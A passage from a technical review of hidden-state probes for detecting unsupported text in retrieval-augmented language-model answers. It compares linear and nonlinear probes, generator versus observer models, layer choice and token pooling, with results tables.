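| Expert annotator | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Linear, best layer | – | – | – | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Linear, ensemble | – | – | – | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
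| Attention pooling, best layer | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Attention pooling, ensemble | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

The random baseline flags answers with the probability that gives the best F1 on the validation data. In practice this is close to flagging every answer, which gives an F1 of $2b/(1+b)$ at a base rate of $b$. The pooling ensemble beats this baseline on all three tasks. It also beats ChatGPT, which scored 0.63, 0.74 and 0.74 when prompted to judge the answers.

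The probes were better at identifying answers with errors than at locating the errors. On the restaurant data, the ensemble's F1 is 0.90 for answers but 0.56 for spans. On the conversation data, its span F1 is 0.81, but random flagging scores 0.75. Flagging every token would also score 0.75 if annotators had marked about 60% of the average reply.

More elaborate probes improved detection only slightly. At the best layer, attention pooling raised span F1 by 0.02 over the linear probe on news and conversations, but did not raise it on restaurants. Combining linear probes from all layers gave about the same improvement, and using both methods raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.04. On whole answers, the ensemble scored 0.01 or 0.02 higher than the best single pooling layer, a difference that was not statistically significant.

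### Do nonlinear probes do better?

A multilayer probe adds a hidden layer between the language model's state and the final score:

$$p = \sigma\left(\mathbf{v}\cdot\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{U}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{c})+b\right),$$

where $\mathbf{U}$, $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{v}$ and $b$ are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With 256 hidden units and a state of 4,096 numbers, it has about a million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe.

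The extra layer lets a probe compare features. Suppose one number in the hidden state, $x$, is +1 if the answer calls a place a pub and −1 if it calls it a café, and another number, $z$, is the same for the source. The answer is supported when $x = z$. No weighted sum of $x$ and $z$ can separate supported answers from unsupported ones with one threshold, but two hidden units can, because $\text{ReLU}(x-z)+\text{ReLU}(z-x)$ is 0 when $x = z$ and 2 otherwise.

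A linear probe is enough if the language model has already made this comparison and stored the result. Rathmayr and colleagues prefer linear probes partly because a multilayer probe could make the comparison itself, so its success would be weaker evidence of what the hidden states contain. This concern doesn't apply if the only goal is a better detector, but they didn't test a nonlinear probe. CH-Wang and colleagues left feed-forward probes to future work, suggesting that hidden units could learn to detect different types of error.

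The strongest results in favour of linear probes come from Lee and colleagues. They used three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets that pair acceptable answers with false or unfaithful ones. Logistic regression on the last token's hidden state, with a penalty on large weights, had an average AUROC of 0.952. A network with 256 hidden units had the same average and differed by at most 0.002 in each of the nine combinations of model and dataset. On instruction-tuned models, a network did slightly worse than logistic regression, at 0.950 against 0.957.

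Lee and colleagues also report that logistic regression matched or beat twelve alternative designs. Eleven have scores on the data they were trained for, ranging from 0.680 to 0.890, while the twelfth only transfers a probe between datasets. But at least eight of the eleven are logistic regressions on transformed inputs, such as the angles between successive layers' hidden states, so the comparison mostly tests which inputs to use, not whether a nonlinear classifier helps. One of these regressions joined the states of three layers and scored 0.870, although the middle layer alone scored 0.941. The joined input contained everything in the middle layer, so the lower score must have come from fitting the extra weights.

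*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) introduces CLAP, a small transformer that applies attention across layers, and reports that it outperforms other detectors, including separate logistic regressions for each layer. When Lee and colleagues tested CLAP, it scored 0.928, below the 0.954 of their five-layer average. CLAP trained on two thirds of the data in each round and the average on four fifths, which may account for some of the difference.

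Their explanation for the success of linear probes is that the two groups of hidden states differ mainly in their means. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the difference between the means. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$, the log-odds that a state belongs to the second group are

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{h} + \text{constant},$$

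so no classifier can beat the best linear one. The real distributions aren't exactly normal, but on TruthfulQA, one of the three datasets, the two groups had very similar spreads. Using only each state's position along $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ gave an average AUROC of 0.834. Removing that direction reduced an unpenalised logistic regression from 0.928 to 0.499, but this is weak evidence against nonlinear structure. Once the means are equal, every weighted sum has the same average in both groups, so a linear probe would fail even if a nonlinear one could still succeed. The direct comparison with a network is better evidence.

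It is unclear whether these results apply to answers based on documents. TruthfulQA has questions and answers but no supplied passages. The other two datasets, HaluEval's dialogues and FaithDial, come with background facts for each conversation, but Lee and colleagues don't say whether they included these facts in the language models' input. If they left the facts out, the probes could not have compared the replies with them.

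The paired answers also differ from natural errors. In a pilot test, Lee and colleagues applied the direction $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ from paired TruthfulQA answers to 817 answers that Qwen2.5 7B had written. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. A linear probe trained on natural answers might still work, but the paired data can't show that it would.

Other comparisons outside RAG disagree. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compares linear and multilayer probes in 18 conditions, across three models and text in English, Hindi and a mix of the two. The multilayer probe did better in ten conditions, by at most 0.03 AUROC, and worse in eight, once by 0.19. Liang and Wang found larger gains on three of four datasets of answers written without supplied documents. On TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.834 to 0.922.

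Liang and Wang's reported gains are open to doubt. Their AUROC and accuracy figures are identical to four decimal places for every probe and dataset. These are different measures, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong. It is also unclear whether both kinds of probe used the same loss. The linear baseline may also have been weak. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe reached 0.918 on TriviaQA answers from the same Llama model, although its training data included TriviaQA answers.

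*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) directly compares four classifiers on Llama 2 7B's document-based answers in RAGTruth. They are logistic regression; a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees; SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's small network; and a classifier that uses features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. The table gives AUROC for each task.

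| Classifier | Question answering | Business descriptions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Sparse-feature classifier | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

No nonlinear method consistently beat logistic regression, and SAPLMA did worse on all three tasks. But each task has only 150 test answers from this generator, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.05, so the small differences could easily be chance. The training data included at most about 2,500 answers from this generator, too few to fairly test a network with many parameters. The logistic regression also used only the last token's hidden state, so the comparison doesn't show whether a nonlinear probe would help after pooling over the whole answer. A linear probe is the sensible default for RAG, but these results can't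 rule out an AUROC gain of a few hundredths from a nonlinear one.

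## Reading the model that wrote the answer or another model

A probe can take its hidden states from the generator or from an observer, a separate model that reads the documents and the finished answer. The choice determines when the probe can run and which systems it can check. Comparing the two also helps explain what probes detect. If a probe works as well on an observer's hidden states as on the generator's, most of the signal must be available from the text itself.

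### The two arrangements

A generator computes hidden states for every token it writes, so a linear probe on them adds almost no computation and can flag an error as soon as it appears. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the system could then go back and rewrite the flagged span. Obeso and colleagues, whose probes detect made-up names and dates, instead had the system stop and output "I don't know" once any token scored above a threshold. They tested it on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions without supplied documents. Without a probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but thresholds strict enough to reduce errors meaningfully also lost about half of the correct answers.

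Probing the model that wrote the answer requires access to its hidden states, which vendors of closed models don't provide. The probe also works only with the model it was trained on, because hidden-state values don't have the same meaning in different models.

An observer probe has neither restriction. The observer processes the passages, question and answer as one text in a single forward pass, without generating anything. Rathmayr and colleagues measured an average time of 60 milliseconds per answer with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 198 milliseconds with a 14-billion-parameter one, both on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) point out that one observer can also serve a system that sends requests to several generators, and that it can be much cheaper to run than a very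 large generator. However, changing the observer requires extracting new hidden states and retraining the probe.

The generator's hidden states could contain information that an observer model's states lack. Suppose a generator adds "in time for the World's Fair" based on something it learned only weakly. Its hidden states might reflect that weak recall, or show that another continuation was almost as likely, while an observer with different training would compute different states. CH-Wang and colleagues expected the generator's states to hold features that a separate classifier could not get directly from the text. But whether the passage supports the phrase depends only on the passage and the phrase, and the observer has both.

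### Observers and constructed errors

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) uses models from Google's open Gemma 2 family as observers. The observer processes a source text followed by a continuation, and a logistic regression classifies its hidden state at the final full stop, where attention can draw on the whole source and the whole last sentence.

The news data came from 2,000 articles with summaries, half from CNN and the Daily Mail and half from the BBC. A GPT-4.1 model replaced one sentence of each summary with either a sentence that used only information from the article or one that included an invented detail. Because a language model wrote both kinds of sentence, the probe could not succeed by distinguishing human from machine writing. It reached an F1 of 0.99 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.97 on the BBC ones.

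The same researchers built a harder test, ContraTales, from 2,000 short stories. The first sentence of each story states a fact, for example, that Jack has been bald for ten years. The next several sentences describe ordinary events without mentioning it. Jack then goes to the barber, for scalp oil in the supported ending and for a haircut in the contradicting one. The probe's F1 was about 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter one. If the two endings are equally common, flagging every story would score 0.67, so the smaller observer's result is modest.

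The news errors are mostly additions, while the ContraTales errors are contradictions. The gap between them fits CH-Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that added errors are easier to detect, although the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

O'Neill and colleagues warn that errors written on request may contain patterns that natural errors lack, in which case their scores would overstate how well the probe works in practice. They consider ContraTales less exposed to this problem, but it may still be affected. In the published examples, the contradicting endings have people swim laps, eat a sandwich or send a text, while the supported endings have them watch from a bench, refuse the sandwich or consult a directory. A classifier might learn something from the endings alone. None of the four baselines tests this, because all four compare the ending with the story.

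### Observers and natural errors

Rathmayr and colleagues tested observers on errors that occurred naturally in generated answers. The observers were Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. For each observer, they trained one mean-pooled linear probe at a middle layer on RAGTruth's 15,090 training answers. On the test answers, AUROC was 0.879, 0.884 and 0.894 for the Qwen models, from smallest to largest, and 0.888 for Llama.

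They write that they know of no earlier work that probes a model other than the generator. O'Neill and colleagues had probed such a model fifteen months earlier, and CH-Wang and colleagues ran a small test of the idea in 2023. The new contribution is the evidence from human-labelled errors that six generators made naturally, which the constructed news errors could not provide.

Observer size made little difference on RAGTruth. Singh and colleagues found the same with seven observers of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, whose best AUROCs ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837. Their detector combines 18 kinds of feature, mostly measures of how each attention head attends to the source, but also the score of a separate text-based detector, so it is not a plain hidden-state probe. Size mattered more on ContraTales, perhaps because small models are less reliable at inferences such as that a bald man doesn't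 need a haircut.

### Probing or asking

A simpler way to use an observer is to ask it whether the answer is supported. Rathmayr and colleagues gave each of their four observers the same text, asked whether any part of the answer was unsupported, and ranked the answers by the probability of "Yes". AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.728 across the Qwen models but was 0.418 for Llama, which is worse than guessing. In every case, the probe on the same model scored at least 0.166 higher.

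Asking a model for a verdict can fail partly because the threshold between "YES" and "NO" is badly placed. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. Yet the difference between its output scores for "YES" and "NO" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the score difference did nearly as well as the probe, with an AUROC of 0.980 compared with 0.989.

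The smallest Qwen observer in the RAGTruth test had a similar problem. It almost never answered "Yes", and its F1 was only 0.239. But AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the shortage of "Yes" answers can't explain why the prompted observers also ranked answers poorly.

The prompt may explain the low prompted scores. Rathmayr and colleagues wrote one template, did not tune it for any model, and treat these scores as lower bounds. Llama's result below 0.5 looks more like a failure of the prompt than a lack of information in the model. The probe also had a large training advantage. It trained on 15,090 labelled answers and so learned RAGTruth's conventions on matters such as empty data fields, while the prompted models saw no examples.

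A few examples in the prompt might not be enough to close the gap. Villuri and colleagues found that four worked examples raised accuracy on the logic test to 82%, mainly by shifting the threshold, with little change in the ranking. A better comparison would fine-tune the observer to answer "Yes" or "No" on the same labelled answers. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that small models' hidden states contain strong evaluative signals even when the models generate poorly, but it used reasoning benchmarks, which don't test whether documents support an answer.

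### Results by generator

The table shows how well the probe on the largest Qwen observer ranked each generator's answers. The last column gives LettuceDetect's scores for comparison. The test set has 450 answers from each generator.

| Generator | Answers with unsupported text | Observer probe, AUROC | LettuceDetect, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 | 0.731 |
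| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 | 0.885 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.886 | 0.882 |

The probe did worst on answers from the two OpenAI models, but only 42 of the GPT-4 answers contain unsupported text, so the GPT-4 score is imprecise. With Gemma 2 9B as the observer, Singh and colleagues' detector did best on GPT-4, at 0.849, and worst on Mistral, at 0.814. They tested on a different part of RAGTruth, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the two results don't consistently show that closed models' answers are harder for an observer.

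All six generators also appear in the probe's training data. To test whether this matters, Rathmayr and colleagues left out one generator at a time while keeping the amount of training data equal. Average AUROC rose by 0.002 to 0.004, depending on the observer. However, RAGTruth gives the same prompts to every generator, so the training data could still have included the test passages with other generators' answers. When the researchers also removed those prompts from training, AUROC fell by an average of 0.003, with an interval across generators from a 0.018 decrease to a 0.013 increase. They conclude that AUROC drops by at most about 0.02 when the generator is absent from the training data.

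That bound applies to generators like the ones in RAGTruth. Leaving out Llama 2 7B, for example, still keeps the two larger Llama 2 models in the training set. A stronger test would leave out a whole model family or use answers from a much newer model.

### Thresholds when errors are rare

At the default threshold of 0.5, the probe's F1 over RAGTruth's whole test set was within 0.006 of the best possible, but its F1 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo dropped to about 0.40. Flagging every answer from these two models would give an F1 of 0.17 to 0.19, so the probe still helps, but it makes many mistakes.

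The default threshold suits these two generators badly because balanced weights trained the probe as if half of all answers were unsupported. If the base rate in use is $b$, and supported and unsupported answers each score as they did in training, the corrected probability $p'$ follows from the probe's probability $p$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

At a base rate of 10%, the last term is −2.2. A score of 0.5 then means a 10% chance of unsupported text, and the chance reaches 50% only at a score of 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would remove many false alarms, but the probe would also miss more errors.

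The correction may be inaccurate for a new generator, whose answers could score differently for reasons unrelated to support. Choosing the threshold on labelled answers from the system in use is safer, although at a 10% base rate a sample of 500 contains only about 50 errors. Averaging the probe's score with that of a second detector, LettuceDetect, raised F1 on the two OpenAI models to between 0.56 and 0.58, with the threshold still at its default.

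### Do the generator's own states add anything?

In the simplest comparison, CH-Wang and colleagues trained new probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and 70B as these models processed answers written by Llama 2 13B. They found no statistically significant difference in detection between the three models. This suggests that a probe doesn't need the hidden states of the model that made the error. However, the three models belong to one family and had similar training, so they may compute similar things. The result also doesn't rule out a small advantage for probing the model that wrote the answers.

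Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained five kinds of classifier to find the first token of each unsupported span in Mistral 7B's answers to RAGTruth questions. The classifiers used the hidden states of either Mistral itself or SmolLM2, a model from a different family with 1.7 billion parameters. They were scored by average precision, on which guessing would score 0.005. Mistral's states did better with the two simplest classifiers (0.172 against 0.130, and 0.205 against 0.193). SmolLM2's did better with the three that also enforce a valid order of labels, and the best of these scored 0.242 with SmolLM2's states and 0.221 with Mistral's.

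The test contained only 57 such tokens, and Gupta and Buscaldi ran each classifier once, so these differences could be due to chance. In the three classifiers that favoured SmolLM2, they also boosted the scores of the rare labels for SmolLM2 but not for Mistral. The 616 tokens that continue a span give a slightly more reliable comparison. The best F1 on these was 0.46 with Mistral's states, 0.46 with SmolLM2's and 0.59 with Gemma 2 2B's, although choosing the best of five classifiers on the test data inflates all three scores.

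Studies of factual truth support the same conclusion. Obeso and colleagues trained detectors on five models and tested each on text from all five. A detector's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on text from its own model. Detectors built on larger models did better regardless of which model had written the text. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) also reports that probes can check other models' outputs using the hidden states of smaller open models.

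Together, the evidence suggests that another model can recover much of the signal by reading the documents and the answer, but it doesn't rule out extra signal in the generator's own states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a signal can escape notice. Its probes used hidden states from the question alone, without documents or an answer, to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Over all questions, probes on the model's own states had no general advantage over probes on other models' states. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so predicting whether another model would succeed was a good substitute for predicting whether this one would. On the factual questions where the models differed, the model's own states had an advantage of about 5%, but there was no such advantage in mathematics.

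An outside model can check an existing answer more easily than it can predict a future one from the question, so the advantage of reading the generator itself may be smaller for detecting unsupported text than for predicting answers. The advantage could still appear where the two models have learned different facts, such as when the generator adds an obscure fact that was absent from the observer's training data.

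For document-based answers, existing comparisons don't settle whether a probe works better on the generator's own states or on those of another model, the observer. CH-Wang and colleagues kept the answers, labels and training method the same, but compared only models from one family. Gupta and Buscaldi compared different families, but with very few errors and some differences in method. A closely matched comparison across families is still missing. It would test a probe on the generator's states against one on an observer's, using the same answers, labels, pooling and amount of training data, and enough errors to detect a small difference. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a probe on a generator's own states under their protocol. Scores from separate studies can't replace this test. The logistic regression that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on Llama 2 7B's own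 states scored well below the observer probe's 0.842 on the same generator, but it used only the last token and about a sixth as many training answers.

RAGTruth includes answers from four open generators, which would make the experiment possible. Researchers could use Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B as observers on their own and each other's answers. If each model did relatively better on its own answers, that would be evidence of a private signal, because a model that was just a stronger observer would do better on both sets.

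## Which layers and token positions carry the signal

Researchers must choose which layer and which token position or positions a probe reads. Probes often do best near the middle of the model, by a margin that depends on the task. In one comparison on RAGTruth answers, the choice of tokens mattered more than the choice of layer.

### How a layer sweep works

Researchers usually choose the layer with a layer sweep. They train one probe per layer on the same answers and labels, then compare the scores. This comparison needs data kept apart from the test set, because the winning layer's score is partly luck. Suppose all the layers of a 40-layer model have a true AUROC of 0.80 and each measured score has a standard error of 0.02. If the measurement errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.84 by chance. (Probes on neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, so the real inflation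 would be smaller.)

CH-Wang and colleagues chose the layer using a validation set, O'Neill and colleagues used validation within the training data, and Rathmayr and colleagues used cross-validation on 5,000 training answers.

The chosen layer can still change from run to run. *MCAIR* (2026) uses probes on a related problem, unfaithful behaviour by AI agents. With three random seeds, its selection procedure picked layers 23, 14 and 31 of Qwen3-14B. The procedure also tuned other settings each time, which may explain some of the variation. But when many layers score about the same, small differences in the data determine which one scores highest. The pattern of scores across all layers is therefore more informative than the number of the best layer.

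### What the sweeps found

CH-Wang and colleagues' probes reached 95% of their peak F1 as early as layer 4 of Llama 2 13B. F1 rose gradually until layers 10 to 20 and then declined. It rose again only for news summaries, from layer 30 to a second peak at layer 40, the last layer.

The 95% figure overstates how well the early layers do, because random flagging also gets a high F1 on some of these tasks. On conversations, random flagging scores 0.79, which is 85% of the best single layer's 0.93. On news summaries, it scores only 59% of the best layer's F1, so 95% would be a stronger result there.

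O'Neill and colleagues found that probe performance plateaued across a wide range of layers. On constructed errors in CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the probe on Gemma 2 9B reached an F1 of 0.98 by layer 17 and stayed above 0.95 through layer 37 of 42. The signal generally emerged by layers 8 to 12, and the best layer tended to be deeper in larger models. However, scores this close to 1 leave little room to see differences between layers.

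Results are clearer on natural errors. Rathmayr and colleagues compared layers in four observer models on RAGTruth and found that the best layer was just past the midpoint in each, for example 12 layers from the end of a 28-layer model. The table gives AUROC from cross-validation on 5,000 training answers. Each of the two single-token rows uses the best layer for its token position.

| What the probe reads | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
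|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of answer tokens, selected layer | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Mean of answer tokens, final layer | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| Second-last answer token | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Last prompt token | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |

Using the final layer instead of the selected one lowers performance by 0.054 to 0.078. The layer sweep covered only the upper half of each model, in seven steps. For Llama, the selected layer was the lowest one tested, so a lower layer might do better.

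Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested layers across the full depth of four Llama and Qwen models. Their detector uses sparse-autoencoder features computed from each layer's hidden states, not the raw states. It did best around the middle layers on RAGTruth's summaries and question answering, but its performance was nearly flat across layers on the business descriptions. The pattern was similar in all four models, so how performance varies by layer seems to depend more on the task than on the model.

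The best layer may be higher when there are no documents to check. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) studies hallucination on question sets such as TriviaQA and MedQA. Across its datasets, the median best layer for the second-to-last token was layer 19 of 28 in the smallest Qwen3 model and layer 57 of 64 in the largest. A layer that detects wrong answers from memory well may therefore be a poor starting point for detecting unsupported text.

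### Detectors that read the last layers

Some detectors for document-based answers read upper or final layers. In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) built one as a baseline for their attention-score method. They tested the final layer and the layers four and eight below it, citing Azaria and Mitchell's results. They averaged hidden states over windows of eight tokens and trained a logistic regression on either question answering or news summaries. They then tested it on another dataset for the same task and on two datasets for the other task.

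The comparison of three layers covered four language models and two training tasks, giving eight combinations. In each combination, a layer's shortfall was the gap between its AUROC and the best method's, averaged over three test sets. The final layer had the largest shortfall in seven of the eight combinations and the smallest in none. In the worst case, a probe trained on summaries using Gemma 2 9B's final layer had an AUROC of 0.316 on HotpotQA questions, far below chance (0.5). The same method scored 0.604 when applied eight layers lower.

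The final layer did better when the task stayed the same. On Llama 2 7B, a probe trained on one question-answering set and tested on another scored 0.739 at the final layer and 0.717 eight layers lower. This is possibly because the final layer carries more task-specific information, which helps only while the task stays the same. Matys and colleagues did not test the middle layers of any model, so their results can't show whether a middle layer would have transferred better.

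*CORTEX* also uses the final layer and reaches a token-level AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on RAGTruth's question-answering task. Its detector compares hidden states computed with and without the documents, so its scores are hard to compare with an ordinary probe's. The paper reports no layer sweep, so it shows that the final layer can work well, but not that it is the best choice.

The most direct evidence for using the last layer comes from Ridder and colleagues, who fine-tuned the language model together with the detector. When they removed the part of Qwen3-4B that predicts the next token and trained the model only for detection, a detector on the final layer had an AUROC of 93.68%, compared with 93.11% for one on the middle layer. For the much smaller Gemma 3 270M, the figures were 83.51% and 81.50%. When they compared the layers of Llama 2 7B without fine-tuning it, they found the clearest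 separation in the intermediate layers.

### Why the middle often wins

Middle layers often do best, but no experiment has settled why. One plausible explanation is that the lowest layers have not yet combined the answer with the documents, while the highest layers are specialised for predicting the next token, which may be only a comma or a full stop. If the answer gives "1899" and the passage gives "1889", detecting the error requires comparing the two dates, which probably takes several layers. Later layers add to the hidden state without overwriting it, but what they add can still make the earlier signal hard to detect for a probe with limited training data.

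Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, offer some evidence for this view. They measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer, which is roughly how many independent numbers are needed to describe how its hidden states vary. Their method compares each hidden state's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If $\mu$ is the second distance divided by the first, then in $d$ dimensions its median is

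$$\mu_{\text{median}} = 2^{1/d}.$$

This is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.04 in twenty, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension.

Across models and datasets, intrinsic dimension tended to peak in the middle layers and often again near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects wording, which returns as the model prepares its next token. Choosing the layer at the first peak gave the best or nearly the best detection, while other rules, such as those based on the size of the training gradients, did not work reliably. These results support the interpretation but are only correlational. Some of the datasets also had no supporting passages.

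The fine-tuning results also fit this interpretation. Once a model no longer has to predict the next token, its last layers can carry other information. But putting the detector on the last layer also lets training adjust more layers, which could explain the gain by itself. The second peak at layer 40 on news summaries and the flat curve on business descriptions fit the interpretation less well. A middle layer is a good default for a frozen model, but comparing layers on the actual task is safer.

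### Attention and feed-forward outputs

CH-Wang and colleagues trained separate probes on each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs. The best feed-forward probes outperformed the best attention probes and came from slightly deeper layers. An ensemble that used only feed-forward states also outperformed one that used only attention states, by a small but statistically significant margin. The feed-forward network runs after attention within each layer, so it can process what attention has just brought in from the documents.

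*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains probes to make routing decisions in RAG. In almost all of its models, probes on full hidden states did best, followed by probes on feed-forward outputs and then on attention weights. Attention weights contain less information than attention outputs, because they record how strongly the model attends to each earlier token but not what information it takes from that token.

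O'Neill and colleagues asked which parts of the model push a probe's score up or down. They used a linear probe on layer 10 of Gemma 2 9B. Because a hidden state is a running sum, the probe's logit is approximately a sum of contributions from everything the model has added so far:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{(10)} + b \approx \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e} + \sum_{k=1}^{10}\left(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}^{(k)} + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{m}^{(k)}\right) + b.$$

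This counts only direct contributions, but a vector that layer 7 adds can also change what layers 8 and 9 compute. The researchers therefore replaced $\mathbf{w}$ with the gradient of the probe's score at the point where each vector enters the sum. The product of the gradient and the added vector estimates that vector's total effect. For example, a product of 2 means making the vector 1% larger would raise the score by about 0.02.

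They averaged these estimates over the last sentences of the 100 texts with the highest probe scores in each dataset. The feed-forward networks in layers 7 and 8 raised the score, layer 8 more than layer 7, and the one in layer 9 strongly lowered it. Other feed-forward layers contributed little. The same pattern appeared in both news datasets and in ContraTales, the stories with contradicting endings. Individual attention heads showed no consistent pattern.

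O'Neill and colleagues describe this as late-layer activity, but layers 7 to 9 are in the first quarter of a 42-layer model. They are late only relative to the probe on layer 10, and layers above the probe could not have contributed. The result also doesn't mean that attention is unimportant, since information from the source can reach the last sentence only through attention. Using only the highest-scoring texts is also a problem, because a feed-forward network that added the same vector to every text, supported or not, would get a large attribution without helping to tell them apart. Comparing these attributions with those for low-scoring texts would address this.

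### Added and contradicting errors

In the edited news summaries, CH-Wang and colleagues found added errors easier to detect than contradicting ones at every layer, and both kinds were generally easiest to detect in layers 10 to 20. The gap is therefore not simply due to probing the wrong layer for contradictions.

They suggest that added errors occur when a model fails to find the information it needs, and contradicting errors when it misinterprets the source. This could explain differences between errors that models make, but people wrote the errors in these summaries. A better explanation for this test is that one kind is harder to recognise when reading than the other. In the Eiffel Tower answer, nothing in the passage resembles "World's Fair", which may be enough to flag the phrase. But "1899" closely resembles "1889", and the model has to match the two dates before it can find the difference.

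The comparison uses F1, so part of the gap could arise because one kind of error is more common in the test set. A probe's overall score on a dataset dominated by added errors may be a poor measure of how well it catches contradictions.

### One token or the whole answer

In the RAGTruth comparison by Rathmayr and colleagues, averaging hidden states over the answer's tokens beat reading a single token by at least 0.070 AUROC at all 28 combinations of observer and layer. For these observers, averaging mattered more than the choice of layer, since even at the final layer the average did better than the second-last token at its best layer.

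The second-last token can draw on the whole answer through attention, but there is no particular reason to expect its hidden state to record every earlier error. O'Neill and colleagues got much higher scores from a single token, the final full stop. In their data, the sentence to be judged always came immediately before that token, whereas RAGTruth's errors can occur anywhere in the answer.

The probe on the last prompt token scored only 0.52. A low score makes sense because the observer has not yet processed the answer at that point. In RAGTruth, six generators also answer each prompt, so all six answers share the same hidden state, whether they are supported or not. But these reasons don't fully explain a score as low as 0.52. The share of answers with unsupported text ranges from 17.8% to 64.3% across RAGTruth's three tasks, and a classifier given only the task would score about 0.73 on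 the test set. The hidden state after a whole prompt should encode the task. Either the 5,000 answers in this comparison had a narrower mix of tasks, or the probe failed to use the task information.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that averaging hidden states across tokens works less well than using the last token, because early tokens cannot attend to later ones. That limitation matters less for detecting unsupported text, since a model can compare a claim in the first sentence of an answer with the retrieved documents without access to later sentences.

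In their own experiments, the last token of the first sentence worked better than the last token of the whole output. They attribute this to repetition and drift near the end of generated text. This position suits short answers that are sometimes followed by irrelevant text. In a long RAG answer, a probe there would miss any error after the first sentence, since the hidden state contains nothing about what follows.

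Researchers can also take the maximum instead of the mean. For each sparse feature, Xiong and colleagues keep the highest value it reaches on any token. They justify this with a theorem about features that are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on a share $p_1$ of the tokens in unsupported answers and $p_0$ in supported ones, with average $\bar p$. If a share $\pi$ of answers is unsupported and each has $T$ tokens, the maximum carries approximately

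$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{2\ln 2}\cdot\frac{T(p_1-p_0)^2}{\bar p}$$

bits of information about the label. The formula holds when $T\bar p$ is much smaller than 1, so that most answers never activate the feature.

This shows that the maximum can preserve a rare signal, but not that it is better than the mean. If a feature is active on at most one token, the mean is the maximum divided by the answer's length, so for answers of equal length both carry the same information. The maximum has a clearer advantage when a feature is weakly active on many tokens and strongly active on the error.

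### Signals before and after an error

A token's hidden state does not depend on later tokens, so a probe that scores individual tokens may be able to detect an error only after the words an annotator would mark. For example, a retrieved passage stating that workers completed a tower in 1889 supports "No one finished the tower before 1889" and contradicts "No one finished the tower in 1889." An annotator might mark "No one" as the error in the second sentence, but the hidden states for "No one finished the tower" are identical in both sentences. Only the states from "in" onwards can reveal the contradiction.

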